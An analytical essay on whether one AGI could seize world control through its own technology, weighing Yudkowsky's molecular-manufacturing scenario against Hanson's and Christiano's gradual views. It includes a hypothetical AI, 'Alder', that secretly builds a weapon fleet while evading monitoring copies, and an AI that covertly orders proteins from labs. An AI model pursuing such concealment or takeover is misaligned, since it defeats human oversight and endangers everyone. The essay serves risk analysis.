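# Could a single AGI take over the world through its own technological breakthroughs?

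## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *AGI Safety from First Principles*, an essay on how humans might lose control of the world to such systems. Ngo sorted the disasters that other writers had described into two kinds. In one, many AI systems gain influence inside companies and institutions until humans no longer control them. In the other, a single AGI gains power mainly through technological breakthroughs, largely apart from the wider economy, and then seizes control of the world. Ngo found this second scenario in the work of the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

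In an economy-independent takeover, a single AI system takes control of the world, and its power comes mainly from technology it developed itself rather than from a growing share of ordinary economic activity. The question here is whether an AI system could do this, not whether it would want to.

The best-known statement of the many-system kind is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano expects machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. He predicts that companies will use it to raise profits and police forces to lower reported crime, and that over time these measures will reflect what people want less and less. Meanwhile, some AI systems will seek influence for its own sake, at first by being useful. In his scenario, society eventually becomes unable to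 recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Humans then lose control without any single system having defeated everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a more orderly version in *The Age of Em*, where human minds emulated in software, or "ems", copy themselves, often in whole teams, and their economy doubles in size in less than a month. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), humans live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks influence, simply because AI becomes the more competitive choice for almost every job.

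Researchers still divide the field by whether they expect a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) puts Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the first camp and Kulveit and colleagues in the second. But an economy-independent takeover is distinguished by the source of the AI's power, and speed and violence are imperfect guides to that. One reader commented under Christiano's essay that its wording leads people to overlook the robot armies that would eventually expropriate humans in that scenario too. Another described a hybrid in which countries let one AI run their whole economy until it has a decisive advantage over humanity, in which case a single AI would take over by the economic route.

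Christiano accepts that if AI advances fast enough, events would start to resemble the single-AI picture, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that, after years of expecting relatively gradual progress, he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A short timetable does not by itself make one route more likely than the other.

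### Why intelligence might bring power

Ngo expected more intelligent agents to end up with more power because they develop new technology and coordinate on a large scale. Humans came to dominate other species by doing both, and the same abilities led to later shifts of power such as the industrial revolution.

Much of the argument from technology rests on speed. In an interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo asked listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, with computers sped up to match. The group would do 500 years of thinking in six months. Given how far technology has come in the last 500 years, Ngo found it "kind of wild" to picture anything near that much progress in years or decades. Chemical reactions, for example, would still take as long as they do now, and Ngo granted that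 these scientists would find it much harder to engage with the external world.

Ngo's essay gives several reasons to doubt the argument. Taking over the world is very hard. People in power generally act when they see their position eroding, and they may find defences that nobody thought of while the threat was abstract. A large advantage in knowledge also does not by itself give control. Ngo doubted that one modern human, sent to the Stone Age with only present-day knowledge, could take over the world of that time. The visitor would know that steel, gunpowder and antibiotics are possible, but would have no mine, furnace or trained helpers, and would have to live among people with spears.

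The analogy only partly fits an AGI, because the visitor has one body and an AGI is software that can run on many computers. But it isolates the step in the argument that needs defending, from knowing more than everyone else to ruling them.

### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at almost all cognitive tasks. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition implies growth of about 19% a year during those four years.

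The two measures can give different results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that rapid gains might occur inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Capability would then have taken off by Bostrom's measure, while economic statistics would show little change. Sarma and colleagues note that some consider this combination particularly concerning, because outsiders would see little of the gains until the laboratory deployed them. A takeover that did not depend on the wider economy would also require these conditions.

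Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by an opponent.

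The definition also has to allow for opponents with advanced AI of their own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that a very advanced system would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose systems are only slightly behind. Much of the recent literature is about advantages held by an AI system's owner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the first actor to build superintelligence, typically a state, keeps it under control and uses it to overpower everyone else. In an economy-independent takeover, by contrast, the AI system itself holds the advantage.

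An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to build a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition doesn't depend on who rules or how well, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could plausibly arise if a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gave someone a decisive lead, because the leader could use its technology to stop anyone else from catching up. A decisive strategic advantage is not the same as a singleton, because an agent could in principle have the advantage and decline to use it.

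### What counts as "single" and as "separate"

Training a large AI model costs far more than copying it. Ngo told Filan that whoever builds one AGI will therefore probably end up with many copies of it. So "a single AGI" may mean thousands of copies of one program, each working on a different part of a problem. The copies count as a single AGI here if they pursue one plan.

Copies of an AGI would not necessarily act together. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, observes that all the instances of one program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because the program might not be a "strategic unit". Different parties could control different instances. For example, a company might sell modified versions to many organisations with different goals, and the copies would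 then be working for much of society.

"Separate from the wider economy" can also be read more or less strictly. On the strictest reading, an AI system would need no outside inputs, so it would generate its own electricity, refine its own materials and make its own chips. On the loosest, it would buy electricity, computer time and laboratory supplies like any other customer but keep every important advance private. Its suppliers would sell it ordinary goods and learn nothing that helped them compete. On a reading between these two, the system would order custom-made parts from firms that do not know what the parts are for. Ngo wrote "largely separate", which allows the looser readings. A system that sold its inventions and grew rich until it owned most of the world's productive capacity would fall outside the claim, even if it acted entirely alone.

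That last possibility matters because inventors normally sell their inventions. Grace remarks that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it to himself to try to take power alone, however promising it looked. In a guest contribution to the same notes, Christiano argues that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is more useful when used at a larger scale. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to rise roughly 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world.

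A participant in the discussion replied that a project would only have to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than outproduce all of it. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looks better suited to production than to war. The economy-independent version of the claim requires a technology whose strategic value is far greater than the resources needed to develop and build it would suggest. Molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom, is the candidate most closely associated with Yudkowsky.

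### The four assumptions

The claim rests on four assumptions, each of which plays a part in the following invented case. Suppose a company trains an AI system called Alder and runs 5,000 copies of it in one data centre. The copies secretly design a small flying machine that can find and disable any weapon, and a factory that can make a million of them in three months from parts anyone can order. The nearest rival is eight months behind. When the fleet is ready, Alder disarms every army in a day and prevents anyone from building a competitor.

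The lead assumption is that one system gets far enough ahead. A lead is the number of months of progress between the most advanced project and the next. Whether a lead is long enough depends on production time, which is three months for Alder's fleet. With an eight-month lead, Alder finishes its fleet before its rival even has a design. With a one-month lead, the rival has been building for two months by then and, at the same rate, has two-thirds of a fleet, so Alder faces an opponent with the same weapon.

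The production assumption is that the system can turn its knowledge into working technology without relying on the rest of the economy. Suppose the flying machine needs a component that only one plant in the world makes, with a two-year waiting list, or that the design fails its first hundred test flights for reasons no simulation predicted. Although Alder's theory is correct, it must then bring in manufacturers and testing grounds, whose staff will ask questions, and its eight months run out before it has a fleet.

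The coordination assumption is that the copies act together. It would fail if, for example, 200 of the 5,000 copies were assigned to monitor the data centre for suspicious activity and reported the factory. It would also fail if the copies working for customers kept serving them and the rest could not agree on a plan. In either case, the technology might be as powerful as before, but there would be no single agent to use it.

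Finally, the control assumption is that the technology defeats opponents even when they react. The fleet may work as designed and still miss submerged submarines. Surviving commanders may retaliate against the data centre or cut its power. Alder could then do enormous damage without being able to govern anyone, which falls short of a decisive strategic advantage.

If any one of the four assumptions is false, there is no economy-independent takeover, though the world could still go the way Christiano describes if Alder fails. Moderate doubts therefore compound. Someone who gives the lead assumption an 80% chance, and each of the other three 80% given the ones before it, gives the whole claim about 41%. The probabilities have to be conditional because the assumptions affect one another. Faster production makes a shorter lead sufficient, and a longer lead leaves opponents with less to react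 with. A plan that needs fewer copies also gives them fewer chances to come into conflict with each other.

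## Yudkowsky's scenario: machines that build from atoms

The best-known defence of the production assumption is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in which an AI system goes from having no tools of its own to building with single atoms in about a week. He drafted it in August 2006, and Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it in their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

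The AI in the chapter thinks very fast, and Yudkowsky gives physical reasons why it could. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second at best, half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the least energy that thermodynamics allows. So a machine could in principle think as a human brain does and do it a million times faster. For such a machine, a year's worth of thinking would take 31 seconds and a week would hold 19,500 years of it. (Yudkowsky rounded the year down; at 31.6 seconds the figure is about 19,200.)

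The figure of a million times human speed refers to what physics permits. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the likely speed on existing computers at 10,000 times human speed or more. Even at 10,000 times, an AI could do 192 years of human thinking in a week.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to answer the common objection that a fast mind must still work through slow physical tools. In it, all of human civilisation is locked in a box and can affect the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. Faster arms are physically possible, because chemical events take trillionths of a second or less. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric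 Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, had analysed molecule-sized arms that would perform more than a million operations a second.

Yudkowsky then sketched one such route. The AI learns enough about how chains of amino acids fold into proteins to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order, some of which already promised delivery within 72 hours. It also finds a person willing to receive the products and mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that responds to outside instructions. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular manufacturing. He guessed that this might take around a week after the AI solved protein folding.

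At that point the AI has what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", equipment that can change the world on a large scale at roughly the speed of the AI's own thought. Molecular manufacturing would qualify because its basic operations are fast and because the machines could copy themselves from atoms, which are identical, ready-made parts found everywhere. Events would then move on the AI's timescale, and humans would react too late to affect them.

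He warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes it more convincing, and he presented the route only as one he had happened to think of. In his view, an AI with thousands of subjective years to spend would presumably find a better one, and if one path were blocked it would try another. The chapter therefore commits him to the claim that some fast route exists. This makes the claim hard to refute by attacking individual steps, but it also means that the steps, even if all of them are plausible, only weakly support the timetable.

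In its first days the plan also depends on other people's laboratories, couriers and chemicals. At that stage the AI is independent of the economy only in the loosest sense described above, in which it buys ordinary services and keeps its purpose private. It would become independent in the stricter sense once the machines existed.

### A factory that needs no suppliers

Yudkowsky explained that later independence in a November 2008 essay, "Total Nano Domination". He first asked why no country or company had compounded a small lead in computing until nobody could catch up, even though people use computers to design better computers. He answered that every computer maker relies on others for most of what it uses. A software company buys its chips from one firm and its electricity from another, and it cannot make either better or cheaper by working harder on software.

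Suppose a firm makes 20% of its product in-house, by cost, and buys the other 80%. If it finds a way to do its own share ten times more cheaply, the cost of the product falls from 100 to 82, and a second tenfold improvement brings it only to 80.2. For a firm that made everything itself, the same two improvements would cut the cost from 100 to 10 and then to 1. In Yudkowsky's terms, improvements can cascade only through the things a group does locally. He thought this limit would have held back both the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart and UberTool, a secretive toolmaking firm that Hanson had imagined.

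He borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe the difference. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so the reaction doubled about every 1,200 generations, or two minutes. If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky thought that using computers to build better computers brings too small an advantage to keep *k* above 1, even for a company that made its own chips and electricity.

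A mature molecular factory might not need outside suppliers. It would take its materials from the surrounding air and soil, since carbon atoms are interchangeable, and it would supply its own power if it could build solar cells. Such a factory has, in Yudkowsky's phrase, swallowed its supply chain. Improving it would improve everything it makes, including the next factory, and no outsider would need to be told. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an older review by the charity evaluator, identifies a similar danger, that the technology could let someone produce new weapons cheaply and in quantity from an extremely small manufacturing base.

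The essay supposes that 100 groups race to build self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. The leader's advantage depends on how long a factory takes to copy itself. If the lead is *L* and this doubling time is *T*, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) factories when its closest rival completes its first.

| Doubling time | Leader's factories when the rival builds its first |
|---|---|
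| 30 days | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 2 |
| 1 day | 128 |
| 6 hours | about 270 million |

If both sides keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes, so the rival does not catch up. If a one-gram factory doubles every six hours, a leader with a one-week head start would have about 270 tonnes of machinery when the rival has one gram. With the one-hour doubling time that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler's work, a week of unchecked doubling would produce more factories than there are atoms in the Earth. A shortage of sunlight or raw materials would stop the growth long before then, but the leader would still be able to use both first.

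### Yudkowsky's own objections

Much of "Total Nano Domination" gives reasons why this race might end without a winner. One is that a machine might make 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. Suppose suppliers deliver parts each month worth as much as ten complete factories. Machines that make half of themselves could use these parts to build 20 new factories a month, and machines that make 99% of themselves could build 1,000. Either way, the supply of parts would limit output, and a supplier could cut it to zero. Output would start doubling only when the machines could make every part themselves. Yudkowsky expected several countries to approach that point at about the same time, so no country would suddenly become the sole owner of a self-copying machine. These countries would also still have their nuclear missiles, which would deter anyone with crude early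 versions.

He also thought design would remain slow after manufacturing became easy. He considered Drexler's calculations properly cautious in every respect except debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want, which suggests that debugging is harder than Drexler assumed.

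After building self-copying machines, the leader in the race would still have to design tools for conquest, such as fusion weapons, or for governing, such as microscopic surveillance devices. A week might be far too short for that. For these reasons, Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual arrival of nanotechnology in which no state, company or small group ever gets a sudden advantage.

He remained worried because the result would be unstable. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% must wait years for someone to build the plant. If everyone had molecular factories, the improvement could be in every weapon the same afternoon. And if the researchers were themselves software, running at 10,000 times human speed, a lead of 50 minutes would equal nearly a year of research. He thought someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably could not take over the world with it,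 because it would come without the industry that makes computers. A molecular factory with a library of designs might be enough, because it could do the manufacturing itself.

The two texts support different parts of the claim. "Total Nano Domination" makes a good case that an owner of mature molecular factories could operate without suppliers, but in the essay human engineers develop the factories gradually and in many places. The 2006 scenario adds an AI that completes the design work, including debugging, in days, so it has a factory before anyone else is close to building one. If the AI cannot work that fast, the technology may still be developed, but with many owners.

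### Protein folding as a test

The scenario's first step has since come true in part. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. For this work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. Yudkowsky has written that in 2008 he thought protein folding would be the hardest step for a superintelligence trying to develop nanotechnology. Sceptics told him then that even a superintelligence might not manage it. AlphaFold 2 is much weaker than a superintelligence and has no general intelligence, and he takes its success as a warning against confident claims about what cannot be computed.

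That is a fair point against the sceptics of 2008, but it doesn't show that thought can replace experiment, because AlphaFold's success depended on a great deal of experiment. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AlphaFold learned from what generations of biologists had measured, rather than working out protein structures from first principles. Its training data included well over 100,000 structures, many of which took months of laboratory work. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, which helps because parts that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. A protein designed for a molecular assembly line would have no relatives to compare. There is also no comparable archive for the later steps, in which protein machines build things that are not protein.

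Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than the chapter's task of inventing proteins that perform set functions in a complex chemical system. Baker's field has made progress on that task, but a working part is still far from a machine that can build its own successor. The episode also contradicted the lead assumption, because DeepMind published the method and released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which made the breakthrough available to everyone, including DeepMind's rivals.

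No one has built a molecular factory in the six years since 2020. Defenders of the scenario say this doesn't refute it, because Yudkowsky's week began when a *fast, general* intelligence could solve folding, and AlphaFold could do nothing else. They add that an AI designing its own machines could choose proteins that fold especially predictably, which is easier than predicting how natural proteins fold. Both replies are sound as far as they go. But if folding was the hardest step and the rest was quick, one might have expected thousands of human chemists with AlphaFold to have made some progress towards a molecular factory by now. Their lack of progress suggests that the harder part is the bootstrapping, which the chapter covers in a single step.

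### Building atom by atom in 2026

The strongest argument that molecular manufacturing is possible comes from living things. Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble almost any protein. Proteins can in turn build harder materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution could not use the best materials because it works by small accidental changes, each of which must be immediately useful. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at best a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond, which makes proteins easy to modify and therefore easy to evolve. An engineer could start from proteins and work towards stronger materials.

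Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, which means pressing reactive molecules together at chosen places instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to make this work with diamond. They planned to demonstrate the basic reaction, build complex structures with it, run many tools in parallel and then construct a factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and sell factories by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 review by a computational physicist, describes how the project went.

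Nearly all the work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool holds its load by bonding to it, so it has to break that bond to let go. In the simulation, pulling the tool back took less energy if the carbon came with it. A tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the carbon behind in four out of five attempts, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded reliably.

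The one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images. The microscope's sharp tip kept losing its atomic shape against the hard surface, and each time the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal to restore it, then move it back. The group then turned to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. By the early 2010s the collaboration had gradually ended. The review called the field "fairly dead" but said a new technique might revive it.

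A new technique has now done so. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, a team at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies that includes Freitas and Merkle, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and joining them into chains. In related work, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, added and removed single silicon atoms as well as carbon pairs. Their method reverses the usual arrangement by standing custom-made molecules on a flat surface as tools and bringing the microscope's probe to them.

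These results bear on an old dispute between the chemist Richard Smalley and Drexler. Smalley argued that any molecular "fingers" would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Drexler never denied the need for many different reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. The two disagreed about whether machines could guide such chemistry at all, and it now appears that they can, at least in simple cases.

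They are still a long way from a factory. Blue and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. A ribosome contains more than 100,000 atoms. A tool that placed one carbon pair a minute (an invented rate) would take 35 days to place that many atoms, if it never made a mistake. Drexler's arms, at a million operations a second, would take a twentieth of a second. Someone also has to make the tools, and nobody has demonstrated a tool of this kind making another. In the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan, the work of 2026 belongs to the first stage and perhaps the beginning of the second.

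GiveWell found little consensus about whether the full technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, thinks it is at least decades away. Forecasts like these are little help in judging what much faster researchers could achieve. The technical objections are more useful because they would apply to an AI too.

In *For FAI*, a 2013 online discussion, a materials scientist compared building machines from atoms to building Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. Moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the computing needed to predict what they will do grows very quickly. With the standard high-accuracy method in quantum chemistry, computation grows with the seventh power of the size of the system, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much. An AI could avoid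 some of this by choosing structures that are easy to predict, as engineers generally do. It would then have to find a complete set of such structures, including all the parts of a machine that copies itself.

A biologist in the same discussion accepted life as proof that molecular machines can copy themselves, but thought it also showed their limits. Cells use a few dozen standard building blocks, make errors at every stage, and burn a great deal of energy to maintain themselves. Rock is already in a low-energy state, so a machine consuming it would need power from elsewhere. Another participant replied that jets outperform birds even though evolution had far longer to work on birds. The biologist answered that jets, unlike birds, have concentrated fuel and an industrial economy behind them.

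This answer is especially a problem for the economy-independent version. Human-made machines often outperform living ones because they do not reproduce themselves, and so can use alloys, fuels and precision parts from thousands of specialised factories. A machine that has to gather its own materials and make all its own parts loses that advantage. Even a defender of fast self-copying machines in the discussion assumed that they would need electricity and a purified supply of every element they used, and pictured something like a modern mine. An AI might run such a mine, but the mine would be hard to hide.

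### How far thinking can replace experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares call inventing such machines mostly a cognitive challenge and do not expect the testing phase to be very long. Their second supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, defends this view but first grants that physical tests limit how much faster thinking can speed up the work. The tests are like the hour in the shop on a three-hour shopping trip, with the other two hours spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it 2.5 times as fast, but no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast, because that hour would remain.

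But a good thinker can shorten that hour too, they argue. It can notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can run many poor tests at once and untangle the results, or build a device that does the experiments faster. Sometimes it can skip the test by designing a machine that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because its methods improved so much. They also cite general relativity, which already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That gave careful readers good reason to accept the theory before astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, by photographing stars during an eclipse.

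The examples are weaker evidence about building a factory than about forming a theory. Most of the physics a molecular factory would need is already known, but nobody knows which of the countless possible designs will work. The physics of diamond was not in doubt when Moriarty's group began, yet the group lost ten months to maintaining a microscope tip. The genome project took 13 years, even with its improvements. Still, an AI that could foresee half of such problems would save a lot of time, and nobody knows what proportion an AI could foresee.

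In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed five limits on the returns to intelligence. Cells, animals and chemical reactions can only go so fast. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well. People impose constraints through laws and through their unwillingness to change habits. Finally, physical laws can't be broken. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not physical laws, and he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Both forecasts are dramatic by ordinary standards, but much slower than the week in Yudkowsky's scenario.

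In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, tried to quantify the limit by simulating agents that test one hypothesis after another in search of discoveries. There are 100 real hypotheses, and the agent can test some of them only after confirming others, as in a technology tree. Most versions of the search also include false hypotheses that lead nowhere. Every test takes the same time for every agent. Intelligence affects only what the agent tests next. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. Luuk set β at 0.9 for a "superintelligent" agent and 0.1 for a "regular" one, and ran each search 100 times.

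On an easy search, where the agents began with 70% of the knowledge and there were no duds, the regular agent needed 22 time units on average and the superintelligent one 12.2, a 1.8-fold advantage. With three duds for every real hypothesis, the advantage rose to 7.5-fold. The superintelligent agent slowed only slightly, to 13.1 units, but the regular agent needed 97.8 because it wasted most of its tests. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a fast takeover, because intelligence gives a big advantage only when a search is full of duds, and such a search takes even the best searcher a long time if the tests are physical. With nine duds per real hypothesis and tests that took 100 units each, the superintelligent agent was 8.9 times as fast as the regular one but still needed 979 units.

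The size of these advantages follows largely from the set-up. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would succeed, the advantage at each step is

(β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*),

where β₁ belongs to the cleverer agent. When *r* is 1, every choice is a good one and the ratio is 1. With *r* at 0.05 it is 6.2, and as *r* approaches zero it approaches β₁/β₂, which is 9 for these two agents because Luuk chose 0.9 and 0.1. Against a weaker agent with β at 0.009 the ceiling is 100, and the superintelligent agent was up to 55 times as fast. So the simulation does not show that a superintelligence would be at most nine times as fast as human scientists. Nobody knows what value of β would describe either of them.

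The design also leaves out most of the shortcuts on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Its agents cannot run tests in parallel, learn about several hypotheses from one result, reason their way to an answer or invent a faster instrument. Luuk acknowledges that the model omits better instruments and that these could make later tests much quicker. But he argues that a new instrument needs testing too, and that parallel experiments do not help when each one depends on the last.

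That reply contains the part of the argument that does not depend on β. A project that needs a certain number of tests in sequence will take at least that number multiplied by the time per test, however clever the planner. By Yudkowsky's own figures, the laboratories take 72 hours to fill an order, so a week allows two rounds. The AI would have to get its first molecular machine right by the second attempt. After that it would have its own tools, and tests might take seconds.

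Whether anyone could design so well with so little feedback is a matter of judgement. In an online exchange about the scenario, one participant gave a 40% chance of success to an imaginary team of humans with a billion years to think about the problem, limited computing and almost no useful experiments. A billion years is about 50,000 times as long as Yudkowsky's AI would have, though the participant added that a superintelligence would be more capable than the team.

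However, an economy-independent takeover does not depend on building the first machine within a week. If the machine took 20 rounds of orders instead of two, the AI would need 60 days. Alder, the hypothetical system with an eight-month lead, would still be ahead of its rival. At 100 rounds it would need 300 days, and its rival would have caught up. More rounds would also give suppliers more chances to question what they are making.

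## Hanson's counter-case: a firm that improves its tools in secret

Two weeks before Yudkowsky described his race between molecular factories, Hanson asked readers of the same blog to imagine they were investors considering a plan from UberTool Corp. This imaginary company has a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Both men's posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

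Hanson accepted that tools can be used to improve one another. If people use tool A to improve B, B to improve C, and C to improve A, each round makes the next one easier, and sometimes this produces a burst of rapid progress. But such bursts usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool, his imagined firm that improves its tools in secret, had even a tiny chance of success. He then asked why anyone who rejected UberTool's plan should expect the same plan to work when the toolmakers are a small team of AI minds, or a single one.

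UberTool's last step is commercial, so its success would not be a takeover independent of the economy. But the thought experiment is about the earlier stage, when a small group has to pull far ahead of everyone else while sharing nothing important. An AI system would have to get through that stage whether it later planned to undersell its rivals or disarm them.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson tested the idea against the case of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart and a skilled team pursued this plan for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought it would be hard to find a better candidate for UberTool. Engelbart had started early with the most powerful invention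 of his century, had foreseen in detail what the tools would look like, and meant his team to use them to make better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A demonstration would have shown Engelbart what a good program does, but he would still have had to discover most of the details that make it work well.

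One team is a small sample, and unlike UberTool, Engelbart showed his work in public and never suggested that his group might take over the world. His failure is good evidence that having the right ideas early does not by itself produce compounding gains. It is weaker evidence about a rich and secretive group, although secrecy would have left him with even fewer users to learn from.

Yudkowsky explained the failure differently. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking happens where a computer can help. Suppose a writer expects new software to save 20% of the work. If most of the work is having ideas, and most of that happens out of sight in the brain, the software might deliver only a tenth of the expected saving, or 2%. A mouse or hypertext system could not improve the hidden part of the work, so it could not turn an ordinary user into another Engelbart. On Yudkowsky's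 account, an AI system that could improve its own way of thinking would not have this limit, so Engelbart's record is little evidence of what it could do. Hanson asked why changes to mental architecture should be treated as a special case, since many earlier inventions also widened the range of things people could improve.

### What decides how far the winner gets ahead

Four days after introducing UberTool, Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how much better the best competitor will be than the rest. One is lumpy design, his term for quality that depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose a product's quality is the sum of equally important choices, and each team gets each choice right or wrong independently. The typical gap between teams, as a share of the total, then shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. With 10,000 choices, it is a hundredth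 of what it would be with one. So if Hanson is right about the thousands of small insights, one team is unlikely to get far ahead of all the others by luck or brilliance.

Some other factors on the list narrow the gap between the winner and its rivals. Information leaks let rivals copy the best design. Shared standards make a leaked idea more useful, because a rival whose product has similar parts can fit the idea into its own. Dependence on suppliers also helps rivals, since a supplier takes part of the winner's gains and may sell the same improved part to others. Other factors widen the gap, as when each win makes the next one easier or a competitor can grab a valuable resource for much less than it is worth.

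Hanson used the list to explain why earlier transitions ended so differently. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every trace of any other kind. Farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because of shared standards. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

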